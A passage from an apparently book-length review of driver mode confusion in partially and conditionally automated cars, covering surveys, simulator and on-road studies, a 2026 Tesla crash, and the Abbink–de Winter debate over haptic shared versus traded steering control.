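Many people share Ben's expectation. For *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (2024), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, most of them in the US and the UK. They asked whether the driver or the car would mainly control speed, distance to the vehicle ahead, and steering after the driver brakes, steers or accelerates in Level 2 and in Level 3, and after the driver receives a takeover request in Level 3. The table shows the percentage who chose the driver in each case.

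| Level and driver's action | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, brakes | 87 | 85 | 77 |
| Level 2, steers | 46 | 47 | 94 |
| Level 2, accelerates | 86 | 73 | 44 |
| Level 3, brakes | 83 | 74 | 52 |
| Level 3, steers | 43 | 43 | 85 |
| Level 3, accelerates | 82 | 67 | 41 |

Most respondents agreed that braking gives the driver control of speed and that turning the wheel gives the driver control of steering. They split almost evenly over whether steering in Level 2 also gives the driver control of speed, and over who steers after the driver accelerates. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so most people had a definite expectation even where they disagreed.

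Kim and colleagues compared the respondents' expectations with the owner's manuals of nine partially automated cars from model years 2021 to 2023. In all nine, cruise control stays on when the driver steers, so nearly half of the respondents would have been wrong about speed in every car. Steering switches off lane centering in only five of the nine. In five cars, holding the accelerator down for a long time switches off at least one function. Because of these differences, a driver who has learned one car's rules perfectly may still make mode errors in a rental car.

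The survey probably overstates how often drivers would be confused on the road. Just over half of the respondents had used adaptive cruise control and only about a third had used lane keeping, so many were guessing about systems they had never used. The introduction to the questions also described actions and events that could turn the automation off, which may have encouraged people to answer that the driver would take over. Because the question asked who would "mainly" perform each task, someone could reasonably answer "the driver" for steering even if lane centering was still helping. The results are best read as the mental models people bring to a new car, before driving it can correct them.

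Similar errors have occurred in a simulator, where Furukawa and colleagues (2003) found that some participants did not expect the car to accelerate even though its adaptive cruise control was active. A driver who makes this mistake may be surprised when the vehicle ahead turns off the road and the car accelerates to its set speed.

Respondents also expected the car to keep control more often in Level 3 than in Level 2. More than 99% said they would keep their hands on the wheel after each kind of intervention in Level 2. In Level 3, 34% said they would keep their hands off the wheel after braking, and 40% after accelerating. That would be unsafe in a car where tapping the brake switches Level 3 off completely, because nobody would be steering.

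A crash in Katy, Texas, shows why an override's effect on the rest of the system matters. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight past the end of a residential street, where it had to turn right, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on (*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, Associated Press, 2026). Tesla's AI chief disputed that the driver was using automation (*NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, Bloomberg News).

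A preliminary finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, partly supports both accounts. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as Level 2, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. Asking whether the system was "on" is therefore too vague, since in the illustrative car a driver who did this would control the speed while the car kept steering. The NTSB does not describe what the Tesla's steering did after the override.

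The finding does not establish what the driver believed about the mode or why the driver pressed the pedal, so the crash is an example of an override, not evidence of mode confusion. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. According to Bloomberg News, it expects to do so in a final report 12 to 24 months after opening the investigation.

### Functions that switch off unnoticed

Drivers can also change the mode without meaning to. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) reports an on-road study in Gothenburg, Sweden. Sixteen people who already drove cars with adaptive cruise control drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a city highway. They could choose between manual driving and Level 2, with Level 3 also available on some stretches. A driver hidden in the back seat took over to imitate Level 3 (the Wizard of Oz method).

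Three of the drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off, six times in all, by pressing the brake or overriding the set speed with the accelerator. They eventually noticed the new mode from the display, but did not understand what had happened. "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to," one said. Their mental model did not include the rule that these actions switch Level 2 off, so they repeated the error.

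A driver who does not notice the display may learn about a mode change only from how the car behaves. In an on-road study of Level 2 driving by Wilson and colleagues (2020), described by Kim and colleagues, drivers often noticed from a change in speed that cruise control had switched on or off. Some realised that they were driving manually only when the car failed to slow down as they expected. That is late to find out, because the driver already needs to brake. Drivers still missed an unintended deactivation even though a sound accompanied the change on the display.

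These errors may become rarer with practice. The accidental deactivations in the study by Wilson and colleagues occurred early in the trials. But drivers can learn from an error only if its cause is clear to them. In Gothenburg, the drivers who repeated their errors could see that Level 2 was off but did not know which pedal press had turned it off.

Functions can also switch off without any action by the driver. When Level 2 in the Gothenburg car could no longer detect the lane markings, it stopped helping with steering but kept controlling speed. The driver was then in the same position as Ana, with cruise control on and lane centering off. During a six-month trial of a Level 2 car, Endsley noted several cases of mode confusion after mode changes that gave the driver no clear feedback.

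### Modes that feel alike

When a car offers several levels of automation, drivers may know that the modes differ without understanding how. In the Gothenburg study, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel in Level 2 but could let go in Level 3. Five of the 16 participants took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, a total of 11 times. Three kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, two of them for the whole time it was active. One of the three reported trying to work out how the two systems differed.

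Hand position alone does not show what these drivers believed. In two of the 11 Level 2 cases, the driver's hands hovered close to the wheel, as if to test whether the car could steer by itself. A driver doing this may have known which mode was active. Likewise, someone holding the wheel in Level 3 may know that they are allowed to let go but not trust the car enough to do it.

Drivers also tried 19 times to activate Level 3 where it was unavailable. The researchers had explained that the car would offer Level 3 when the conditions were right, but some drivers kept pressing the buttons without an offer. The published paper gives the number of these drivers as four in the text and 15 in a table. Four is more likely, because *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), a further analysis of the same drives, attributes all errors involving an inappropriate or unnecessary action to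 five people.

That analysis combined video, the drivers' comments and interviews to find the causes of 64 errors. It classed 25 of them, by eight drivers, as mode confusion, and traced 24 of the 25 to uncertainty about what each system was for. This happened with both displays the researchers tried. However, the category includes drivers who did not understand that Level 3 allowed them to stop supervising. A driver can have this faulty mental model while knowing that Level 3 is active, so the 25 cases do not all show that drivers thought the car was in a different mode.

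A brighter "Level 3" symbol might help a driver who thinks Level 2 is active, but it would do little for one who reads the symbol correctly and believes that both levels require supervision. Some Gothenburg participants kept this belief despite instructions before the drive. Several argued that the driver is legally responsible whatever the car is doing.

Drivers can misread a signal when modes are similar. When two drivers received a request to take over from Level 3, they adjusted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the two buttons that would end the mode. Novakazi and colleagues explain that these drivers thought they had not been holding the wheel properly. They treated the takeover request like the hands-on reminder that a Level 2 system gives. In the 2024 survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 73% said they would respond to a takeover request by putting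 their hands on the wheel, and only 34% said they would press a button.

Steering support can also give drivers the wrong idea. For *Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), 20 people drove for about 90 minutes around San Francisco in a car with Level 2 and a simulated Level 4 mode, which drove by itself in dense traffic and locked the steering wheel. Some said that in Level 2 they felt as if they were competing with the car for control. Designers may intend the steering support to keep drivers involved, but it gave these drivers the impression that the car wanted to take over and that they could disengage. An icon indicated that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, but many overlooked it until they heard a warning.

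Only two of the 20 participants correctly felt responsible in Level 2 and not responsible in Level 4. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that only 10% understood the modes and their responsibilities correctly. This conclusion probably overstates the drivers' confusion. Most participants felt responsible in both modes, and ten explained that they felt responsible in Level 4 because they were in the driver's seat. Someone can know that the car is driving and still feel responsible for what it does.

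Continuing to watch the road in Level 4 is also a fairly safe error, because the driver loses just the convenience of the system. A driver who stops watching in Level 2 removes the system's only backup. Just one participant said they felt less responsible in Level 2 because the car was steering, accelerating and braking, and just one because it performed so well that it did not need them. However, the interviews took place after a first drive, and people may be more willing to tell a researcher that they felt responsible than that they did not.

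### Habits carried over from a higher level

A driver who has just spent several minutes in Level 3 may keep behaving as if it were still active. This could explain some of the hands-off driving in Level 2 in Gothenburg, where the car offered Level 3 four times in each direction, for a total of about 16 minutes. Kim and colleagues suggest that using Level 3 may have increased drivers' trust in the car as a whole, so that they let go of the wheel in Level 2 even if they had noticed the change of mode. The study had no comparison group that drove only in Level 2, so it cannot separate the effect of using Level 3 from drivers' misunderstanding of Level 2 itself.

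In a simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues, drivers who alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 lost mode awareness and made more mode errors than when only Level 2 was available, according to Kim and colleagues. This could mean that drivers carry habits from one mode into the other, but switching also gives them more to remember and more chances to miss a change.

A later simulator experiment with 45 drivers tested proactive interference as an explanation, in which something learned earlier makes something newer harder to recall. Drivers who had learned that they could look away in Level 3 might have trouble remembering that they could not in Level 2. If so, a short period of manual driving between the two levels should help by separating the old rule from the new one. The experimenters recorded how much drivers looked at areas relevant to driving and interviewed them to find out what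 they understood.

The results suggested that drivers paid less attention in Level 2 because using a very reliable system had led them to rely on it too much. They did not support a loss of mode awareness as the cause. This fits a simulator study that Kurpiers and colleagues cite, in which drivers paid less attention during their second Level 2 drive than during their first.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A few seconds of manual driving, or a clearer signal that Level 3 has ended, might help a driver who has not noticed the change. A driver who knows that Level 2 is active but has never seen it fail would get no new reason to watch the road from either remedy. The 45-driver result comes from one simulator experiment that used gaze and interviews, which are indirect measures of what drivers believed at the time. It does not rule out carry-over in other cars or after longer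 periods in Level 3.

Drivers may also expect to return to the mode they were using before. When Level 3 ended in the Gothenburg car, the driver had to drive manually, even if they had been using Level 2 before it. Three participants were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover request, and two of them had expected Level 2 to come back. If those two had acted on that belief, they would have waited for the car to steer and brake when neither function was on. None of the three showed this confusion after later requests.

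The 2024 survey seems to contradict this, since fewer than 10% of respondents expected the car to control speed, distance or steering after a takeover request. But the scenario described a car asking the driver to take over, which nearly told respondents the answer, and it didn't mention an earlier mode the car might return to. The Gothenburg drivers had been using Level 2 a few minutes earlier. Their expectation was also quite reasonable, because a car that switches from Level 2 to Level 3 could just as well switch back. After a longer period in Level 3, they might have forgotten which mode came before it.

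Experience with other cars can mislead drivers in the same way. Novakazi and colleagues traced 12 of the Gothenburg errors in which drivers did something inappropriate or unnecessary to habits from their own cars. One participant said the Level 2 system worked like the adaptive cruise control in any other car. Another 12 came from expectations drivers had formed elsewhere, often from the media. One driver wanted to use Level 3 in the city after reading that it worked well there, although the researchers had explained before the drive that it would not be available on city streets.

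## The case for steering together with the automation

Ana ran wide at the bend because her swerve around the debris had switched lane centering off. In a car with haptic shared control, the steering assistance would have stayed on. She would have pushed against a force in the steering wheel to pass the debris, then felt that force steer the car back towards the middle of the lane.

David Abbink, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, believes designers could avoid most of the problems with supervised automation by having the driver and the automation steer together. In his part of the debate published by de Winter and colleagues, he accepts all six pitfalls but blames them on the choice to trade control between driver and automation, not on automation itself.

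Abbink's argument starts from the Level 2 driver's responsibility for whatever the car does. Traded control takes this driver out of the steering loop, then relies on warnings and displays to bring them back. Abbink concludes that a driver who is still responsible should never leave the loop. Keeping the driver in the loop can use the same cameras and software as traded control. They calculate a steering angle, and the car can either carry it out while the driver watches or turn it into a force on a wheel that the driver is holding.

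The drawback is that the driver can't let go of the wheel and do something else. Abbink replies that a Level 2 driver shouldn't be doing that anyway. He considers traded control the better design once a manufacturer is willing to take responsibility while the automation is active, so his case does not extend to Level 3.

Pilots have traded control with autopilots for decades, but Abbink argues that their situation differs from a driver's because airlines select and train them, and they work in pairs, follow checklists, get help from air traffic control and usually have far more time to react. He also exempts automatic emergency braking, because it acts only at the last moment, for example with less than 0.8 seconds left before impact, and drivers don't keep a foot on the accelerator expecting it to stop the car.

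In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) condensed decades of advice on automation into four guidelines. The human should: (1) always remain in control, with smooth shifts between levels of automation; (2) receive continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are; (3) interact with it continuously; and (4) benefit through better performance or less work. A system that is either on or off has trouble meeting the first three.

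### The horse and the gas pedal

The best-known picture of such a partnership comes from a NASA report, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003). The report describes a cyclist and a mounted policeman crossing a crowded park. The cyclist is late for an appointment but has to stop to read the map, because nobody can read one while steering between trees and people. The policeman can attend to other things because his horse avoids obstacles by itself, and he feels what it is doing through the reins and the saddle. He can use a tight rein to control the horse directly, or a loose rein to leave more of the work to it.

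The horse metaphor is meant to give people a mental model of the car. Designers cannot pass on their understanding of a machine directly, so users have to work out how it operates from its appearance, behaviour and instructions. A familiar comparison gives them a first model to refine through use, as the desktop metaphor did for people learning to use computers. Someone who thinks of a car as a horse might expect it to avoid obvious obstacles, to hesitate in unfamiliar places and to need watching.

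Flemisch and colleagues add that horses are imperfect and that riding takes vigilance and considerable training. The story also fits partial automation less well than it first appears, because the mounted policeman is better off than the cyclist in being able to look away, which a Level 2 driver must not do. Abbink uses the reins from the metaphor but leaves out the map reading.

The Delft researchers applied the idea to speed before steering. A haptic gas pedal uses the same measurements as adaptive cruise control to push against the driver's foot. *Study on Driver's Car Following Abilities Based on an Active Haptic Support* (2006) reports a field test of a prototype whose push depended on time to collision and on time headway, the number of seconds by which one car follows another. The force grew as the situation became more critical, so the driver could feel the gap closing as well as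 see it. The prototype could also apply some braking.

The pedal that Abbink and colleagues describe also gets stiffer as the car in front gets closer. However stiff it becomes, it cannot drive the car, because the car accelerates only when someone presses the pedal. A steering wheel turns both ways, so a motor that holds it stiffly enough at a chosen angle is steering automatically. Shared steering can therefore range from manual driving to full automation, while a pedal can only discourage the driver from going faster.

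The pedal also works only while the driver's foot is on it. Mulder, Pauwelussen and colleagues (2010) found in *Active Deceleration Support in Car Following* that the pedal's cues improved normal car-following and reduced the number of adjustments drivers made, but that drivers moved their foot to the brake in more critical situations.

### Two springs on one wheel

In a simple model of what the driver feels at the steering wheel, the motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the automation has calculated. The driver's arms act like a second spring that pulls it towards the angle the driver wants. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Who's the Boss?* that drivers can change the stiffness of their own spring. Gripping harder and tensing opposing muscles stiffens the arms and overrides the automation, while relaxing lets the automation steer.

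Let θ be the angle of the wheel, θa the automation's target and θd the driver's target. Ka and Kd are the stiffnesses of the two springs, in newton metres (Nm) of turning force per degree. The automation then applies a torque of Ka(θa − θ) and the driver a torque of Kd(θd − θ). If the wheel has no resistance of its own, it comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

Ka(θa − θ) + Kd(θd − θ) = 0

θ = (Ka·θa + Kd·θd) / (Ka + Kd)

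The wheel settles at an average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness. Suppose the camera has picked up a track of tar that veers to the right, so the automation's target is 10°, while the driver wants to go straight, at 0°. With Ka = 0.2 and Kd = 0.6 Nm per degree, the wheel settles at (2 + 0)/0.8 = 2.5°. The wheel is then 7.5° short of the automation's target, so the automation pulls with 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 Nm. It is 2.5° past the driver's target, so the driver's arms resist with 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 Nm.

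Putting the wheel angle back into either torque gives the pull for any pair of targets:

pull = Ka·Kd / (Ka + Kd) × (θa − θd)

If the stiffnesses stay the same, the pull is proportional to the gap between the targets, so halving the gap to 5° halves the pull to 0.75 Nm. This is the physical basis for the claim that drivers can feel the automation's limits. The driver in the example feels the wheel tug towards the tar before the car leaves its lane, whereas a driver with their hands in their lap has to wait until they see the car drift.

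A driver who notices the tug can tense their arms until Kd reaches 1.8, which brings the wheel back to 1° with a pull of 1.8 Nm. Relaxing them until Kd is 0.2 lets the wheel move to 5°, with a pull of 1 Nm. To hold the wheel exactly straight, the driver has to supply the full 2 Nm, for example by aiming about 3.3° to the left. If the driver lets go, Kd is zero, the wheel goes to 10°, and the car follows the tar just as it would under traded control.

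When the targets agree, the pull is zero no matter how stiff the springs are. The driver feels nothing, just as they would in this model if the automation were off.

A real wheel gives the driver a little more to go on. van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, uses a fuller equation, in which the torques from the driver and the controller together have to overcome the inertia, damping and stiffness of the steering system:

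total torque = J·θ̈ + B·θ̇ + K·θ

J is the inertia, which resists changes in turning speed, and B is the damping, which resists the turning itself. K is a stiffness that pulls the wheel back to the centre. Suppose K is 0.2 Nm per degree and both targets are 10° for a bend in the road. The wheel settles at 8°, with the driver supplying 1.2 Nm and the automation 0.4 Nm. If the automation cuts out, the wheel slips back to 7.5° and the driver's share rises to 1.5 Nm. The extra 0.3 Nm in the driver's hands signals the failure, although it may be too little to notice. If the automation cuts out while nobody is holding the wheel, the wheel swings back towards the centre and the car leaves the bend.

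### How stiff the automation should be

Raising Ka gives the automation more control over the car's path and makes it harder to override. In the table, the driver is the same as in the tar example, with Kd = 0.6 and a target of 0°, and only the automation's stiffness changes.

| Ka (Nm per degree) | Where the wheel settles | Pull the driver feels | Torque needed to hold the wheel straight |
|---|---|---|---|
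| 0.2 | 2.5° | 1.5 Nm | 2 Nm |
| 0.6 | 5° | 3 Nm | 6 Nm |
| 1.8 | 7.5° | 4.5 Nm | 18 Nm |

The torque a driver needs to override the automation completely rises in direct proportion to Ka. At very high values of Ka, the driver holds a wheel that turns by itself, which is effectively automatic steering.

Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. A loose rein gives the automation high authority, and a tight rein gives it low authority. A stiff wheel helps when the automation is right but hinders the driver when it is wrong, so neither level suits every situation. Shared control improves lane keeping and reduces workload compared with manual driving, and Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) note that stronger forces generally increase both effects. In an abstract steering task at Delft, high authority also improved performance and reduced effort, but it increased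 workload when the person and the controller were in conflict.

Most designers have set the steering-wheel forces by trial and error. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the literature offers guidelines for tuning the guiding torques but none for the stiffness, which designers usually keep constant. The alternative is to make the wheel stiffer as danger grows, so that the driver can easily overrule the automation on an empty road but must use more force near the edge of the lane.

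Variable stiffness makes it harder for drivers to learn from what they feel, because the same force can correspond to different amounts of disagreement. With Kd at 0.6, a pull of 1.5 Nm corresponds to a disagreement of 10° when Ka is 0.2, but only 5° when Ka is 0.6. In the controller that Bhardwaj and colleagues built, torque also grows the longer a disagreement lasts. Drivers may sense from such forces that something needs attention without being able to tell how far the automation's target is from their own.

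Lane changes are the most common source of conflict between driver and automation. A controller with a single target in the middle of the lane will resist a driver who wants to overtake. In an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, guidance improved lane following by at least 30%, but drivers hit more objects placed in the middle of their path than when steering manually. Tsoi and colleagues tried to solve this by having the controller switch its target to the next lane when the driver pushed hard enough and the road allowed it. To the driver, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn indicator reduced the resistance.

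Such designs support Abbink's claim about mode awareness. If steering against the automation only changes the balance of forces, Ana has no mode change to miss. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on the same principle, so that drivers can intervene without deactivating the automation. This approach does not remove every mode error, because lane centering may still drop out where the markings fade, and speed control remains a separate function with its own rules.

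### From felt forces to faster recovery

Abbink expects continuous steering to help with the other pitfalls too. Drivers keep practising, their workload stays more even, and they can't start reading a book. The steering force can also build up gradually, which avoids the false alarms and late alerts of a warning with a fixed threshold. He concedes that drivers may still respond to the help by driving faster, but thinks designers can anticipate this.

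His central claim, though, is that feeling the automation's forces through the wheel teaches drivers its limits, which leads them to trust it only as much as its reliability warrants and so to recover faster when it fails. For example, a car's lane centering might drift towards the exit wherever the right-hand marking disappears. A driver holding the wheel feels a tug to the right at the first exit and corrects it. After a few more exits, the driver knows that the system handles ordinary stretches well and exits badly, so they relax on the open road and grip the wheel more firmly as an exit approaches. When the car pulls towards the next exit, they correct it at once.

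Felt forces can also speed recovery directly, because a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can resist an unexpected pull before understanding it, much as a cyclist corrects a wobble. Abbink counts these fast reflexes as another advantage of shared control. A driver who relies on them may recover just as quickly without knowing any more than before about what the automation can do.

Abbink and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Della Penna and colleagues in which the controller helped drivers avoid obstacles. When an obstacle appeared, the controller reduced the wheel's stiffness around the angle that would take the car into it, so drivers could steer away more easily to either side. In the most critical cases the stiffness became negative, so drivers had to make an effort to keep heading for the obstacle. Drivers with this support crashed less often than unsupported drivers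 and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. Abbink and colleagues take the shorter response time as a sign that drivers were reacting at the level of muscles and reflexes.

### Steering through curves

Most experiments on shared control test the more basic requirement that drivers accept the forces and steer better with them. In 2012, Mark Mulder, Abbink and Boer asked 42 people of varying age and driving experience to drive through curves in a simulator without a moving base. They compared shared control with manual steering and with the automatic controller steering alone at three settings.

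With shared control, drivers reversed the steering wheel 16% less often than in manual driving, and the spread of their steering angles was 15% smaller. They also stayed closer to the intended path, with an 11% smaller peak error. They performed better with less work, as the fourth Delft guideline requires.

Abbink reports that when the controller applied fairly weak forces, it and the driver together kept the car in its lane better than the driver alone, or the controller alone with nobody holding the wheel. But shared steering did not beat the best automatic steering, since full automation cut the peak error by 35% compared with manual driving. De Winter's reply emphasizes how modest such gains are. Abbink sees them as an incentive for drivers to keep steering, and expects the real benefit to come when the automation reaches its limits.

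The curve experiment cannot show that benefit because it compared shared control with manual driving and with automation on its own, but not with a driver who supervises automation and has to take over. The paper concluded that shared control kept drivers in the loop. This is true of physical control, since shared control requires drivers to steer, but better lane keeping does not show whether they were monitoring the road or understood the controller.

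In Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, guidance reduced the visual demand of steering by about 29%, which Abbink and colleagues count as a benefit. A driver could use the spare attention to look further ahead. But the result is also a reason for caution, because manual drivers keep their eyes on the road partly out of need, and guidance reduces that need.

### Recovering when the automation fails

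The most striking result in favour of shared control comes from *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008). Ten people aged 18 to 59 drove a moving-base simulator along a winding 3.5 km two-way road with a 50 km/h speed limit. They steered with a sidestick, a small joystick that a motor could push against their hand. Each drove manually, in a tight-rein mode with slight forces on the stick, in a loose-rein mode with much stronger forces, and with full automation, which let them take their hands off the stick. In some runs they also did a visual search task on a screen to their lower right.

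Full automation freed a great deal of attention. Drivers completed an average of 35.2 search tasks with it, compared with 6.6 in manual driving. At the end of each participant's last run, the automation failed in a curve. All five people using full automation left the road, while the five using the loose-rein mode stayed on it, although some drove briefly in the opposite lane.

Ten people is a very small sample, and the published results are preliminary and include no statistical analysis. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the mode had made no difference and five of the ten were going to leave the road anyway, the probability that all five would be in the full automation group is 1 in 252.

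The cause of the difference is less clear. De Winter and colleagues describe the failure as silent, but in the original account an acoustic warning signalled it. The drivers therefore did not have to detect the failure from a change in the forces, as a driver following a track of tar would. Both groups heard the warning, but the loose-rein drivers were better placed to act on it. They were holding the stick and, because this mode required them to add some force in curves, were already steering when the automation failed. The experiment had no group that rested their hands on the stick while the automation did all the steering, so the advantage could have come from the guiding forces, from active steering or from having a hand on the stick.

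Bhardwaj and colleagues compared shared and traded control more directly, with 11 drivers in a simple simulator. The car travelled at a constant 10 metres per second along a road with ten obstacles that each came into view 40 metres ahead, leaving about four seconds to avoid them. In every run, two obstacles were invisible to the driver, so the automation had to avoid them, and another two were missing from the data the automation received, so the driver had to avoid those.

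Each driver completed three runs with shared control and three with an autopilot that they switched on and off with a button on the wheel. In a third arrangement, called active safety, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. The autopilot did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and active safety did worst when the driver could not see one. Shared control gave the best overall results, although drivers using it occasionally hit obstacles that both they and the automation could detect.

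This experiment supports the claim about recovery better than the sidestick study does, because it tested all the arrangements with the same kinds of fault. But some of the autopilot's disadvantage may come from the button needed to override it, which many real cars do not require. The participants also knew in advance that the automation would miss some obstacles, and each run lasted only about 90 seconds. They had little opportunity to become complacent, as a supervising driver usually has by the time a recovery is needed.

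### Smoothing the return to manual driving

Shared control can also help a driver who has been out of the loop. Van Dintel tested this in a moving-base simulator with 30 drivers, who travelled at 100 km/h on a straight three-lane motorway while playing *Angry Birds* on a touchscreen. Whenever a stationary vehicle appeared in their lane, a beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over, with five or seven seconds left to change lanes.

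Each participant drove once with each of two kinds of handover. In the traded version, the automation switched off completely as soon as the driver pressed the brake or turned the wheel with a torque of more than 2 Nm. In the shared version, the same action reduced the steering support to a cooperative level. The wheel then guided the driver through the lane change, and the driver could keep the guidance on, switch it off or return to automated driving. Each drive included ten takeovers, for a total of 600.

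Drivers steered more steadily with the shared handover. Their position varied less, their peak sideways acceleration was lower, and they moved out of the obstacle's path with more time to spare. But they passed closer to the obstacle. The controller always planned a four-second lane change. When drivers had five seconds and took about two to react, they had only about three left for the lane change, so the guidance held them back. Drivers and controller pushed against each other more in these urgent takeovers than in the seven-second ones.

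Four collisions occurred with the traded handover and one with the shared handover, but this difference is weak evidence about the effect of the guidance. In all five cases the driver failed to react in time, and the two handovers were identical until the driver intervened. For the same reason, reaction times did not differ significantly. In urgent takeovers, for example, they averaged 1.98 seconds with the shared handover and 2.07 with the traded one. A logging error also gave drivers five seconds instead of seven in 45 of the traded takeovers. Van Dintel analysed these as urgent, so the traded handover had more urgent takeovers than the shared one.

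The experiment shows that guidance can steady a driver's steering after a takeover. It does not test Abbink's proposal that drivers should stay in the loop throughout, because all the drivers had let go of the wheel and were playing a game until the takeover beep. The arrangement is closer to Level 3 with steering guidance added at the takeover. It could still be useful in a car that offers both levels, where a manufacturer might use traded control on the motorway and shared control during the handover.

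### Knowledge and trust

Experiments therefore give some support to recovery, the last step in Abbink's chain, and to the effect of forces on ordinary steering. They have barely tested the steps in between. To test those steps, researchers would have to ask drivers what the automation can and cannot do, and check whether those who had felt its forces gave better answers.

Flemisch and colleagues came closest when they asked participants whether each mode was easy to understand. Drivers generally rated the haptic design well, but self-ratings cannot show whether they understood it correctly, and they gave these ratings before the failure. Van Dintel's participants rated the two handovers for usefulness and satisfaction, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Those ratings measure whether participants liked the support, not whether they trusted it to the right degree.

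The failures in these experiments also gave drivers little to learn from. The sidestick drivers experienced only one failure, at the very end. In the obstacle experiment, the automation missed obstacles chosen at random, so drivers could not have learned to predict the next miss by feeling the wheel. The limits of real automation often follow a pattern, as with the missing markings at an exit. To learn such a pattern, a driver has to meet it several times and recognise that the pull in the wheel came from the automation's mistake, not from the road or their own steering.

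The advocates have been open about this gap. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues hypothesised that continuous forces help drivers stay aware of the situation and catch the automation's errors more easily than on-off alerts do, but said nobody had yet proved it. They also noted that most studies compared shared control with manual driving, assumed perfect automation, and paid little attention to trust, overreliance or long-term use. In the later debate, Abbink writes that a feel for the interaction "may help" drivers build a mental model, but concludes that continuous engagement "allows" them to build one. The experiments he cites there, on curves and on a failure, measured how people steered.

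## The case for handing steering over completely

Joost de Winter, Abbink's colleague at Delft and his opponent in the debate, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of experiment. He sees no reason to involve a person in the steering if a driver and a controller together keep the car only slightly closer to its path than the driver alone, and a well-tuned controller by itself does better than both. Sharing the steering also leaves it subject to the driver's distraction, slow reactions and misjudgements.

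The argument goes back to Sheridan, who asked in a 1995 paper whether "human-centred automation" was a contradiction, since a system that depends on a person is not fully automatic. According to de Winter and colleagues, Sheridan pointed out that human input can be slow and unreliable, which is why designers of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants exclude operators from the control loop at critical moments. Bainbridge had already made much the same point about processes that can fail within seconds.

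De Winter thinks driving is an excellent candidate for this treatment. Around 1.35 million people die on the roads each year, often for reasons as ordinary as a missed red light, and he wants critics to weigh the crashes that automation contributes to against the lives it saves. He accepts that supervising drivers lose situation awareness and rely too much on the automation. But he considers serious failures rare, and a failure just before a curve, as in the sidestick experiment, even rarer. Investigators study fatal crashes, as they do in aviation, and engineers can then remove the causes.

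Petermeijer, who has the last word in the debate, objects to how de Winter uses human error. The law makes drivers responsible for their cars, so a car that works as designed is never blamed, and nearly every crash counts as the driver's mistake. Relying on investigations also has a drawback, because they begin only after a crash. If a driver wrongly believes that the car will brake for a broken-down van, investigators have nothing to study until that belief leads to a crash.

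### What guidance gains in the lane, and what it costs in speed

Automation is already better than people at the tasks researchers usually use to test shared control. In vehicle tests from 1998, a controller that followed magnets buried in the road kept to the middle of the lane more accurately than a human driver. Adaptive cruise control holds a nearly constant gap. The benefits of shared control look small by comparison, and de Winter and Dodou criticised it on those grounds in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* in 2011. In one car-following experiment, drivers kept a slightly less steady gap with a haptic gas pedal than without it.

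De Winter's main example of a small gain comes from *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017). In this study, 24 people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a curving 13.9 km road, in a single lane marked by cones and only 2.2 metres wide. Most earlier experiments had fixed the car's speed, but these drivers chose their own. They were told to drive as they normally would and hit as few cones as possible.

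Each participant drove manually and with three kinds of guidance. One applied forces continuously. Another did the same up to 125 km/h, then faded the forces to zero at 130 km/h. The third applied forces only when the car was about to leave the lane.

| Steering | Mean speed (km/h) | Mean distance from lane centre (m) | Time outside the cones | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 105.7 | 0.087 | 7.2% | 48 |
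| Continuous guidance | 113.3 | 0.074 | 3.4% | 33 |
| Guidance that fades at high speed | 106.4 | 0.074 | 3.3% | 33 |
| Guidance near the lane edge only | 108.3 | 0.086 | 3.9% | 42 |

Continuous guidance brought the car 13 millimetres closer to the lane centre on average, but it also raised the mean speed by more than 7 km/h, which gives a car about 15% more energy in a crash. De Winter concludes that shared control offers little benefit and leads to behavioural adaptation, one of the problems it is supposed to solve.

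The 13-millimetre difference understates the benefit of guidance, though, because a very narrow lane leaves little room for the average to improve. Drivers spent less than half as much time outside the cones with guidance. On a wider road, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter found a mean distance of 0.23 metres for manual steering and 0.14 or 0.16 metres with guidance. In the cone experiment, drivers with continuous guidance also had more time before they would reach the edge of the lane than manual drivers, even though they were going faster. But in a sharp bend at the end of the route, the two largest errors, of 1.4 and 0.6 metres, both came from drivers with continuous guidance, who had entered the bend at 135 and 117 km/h.

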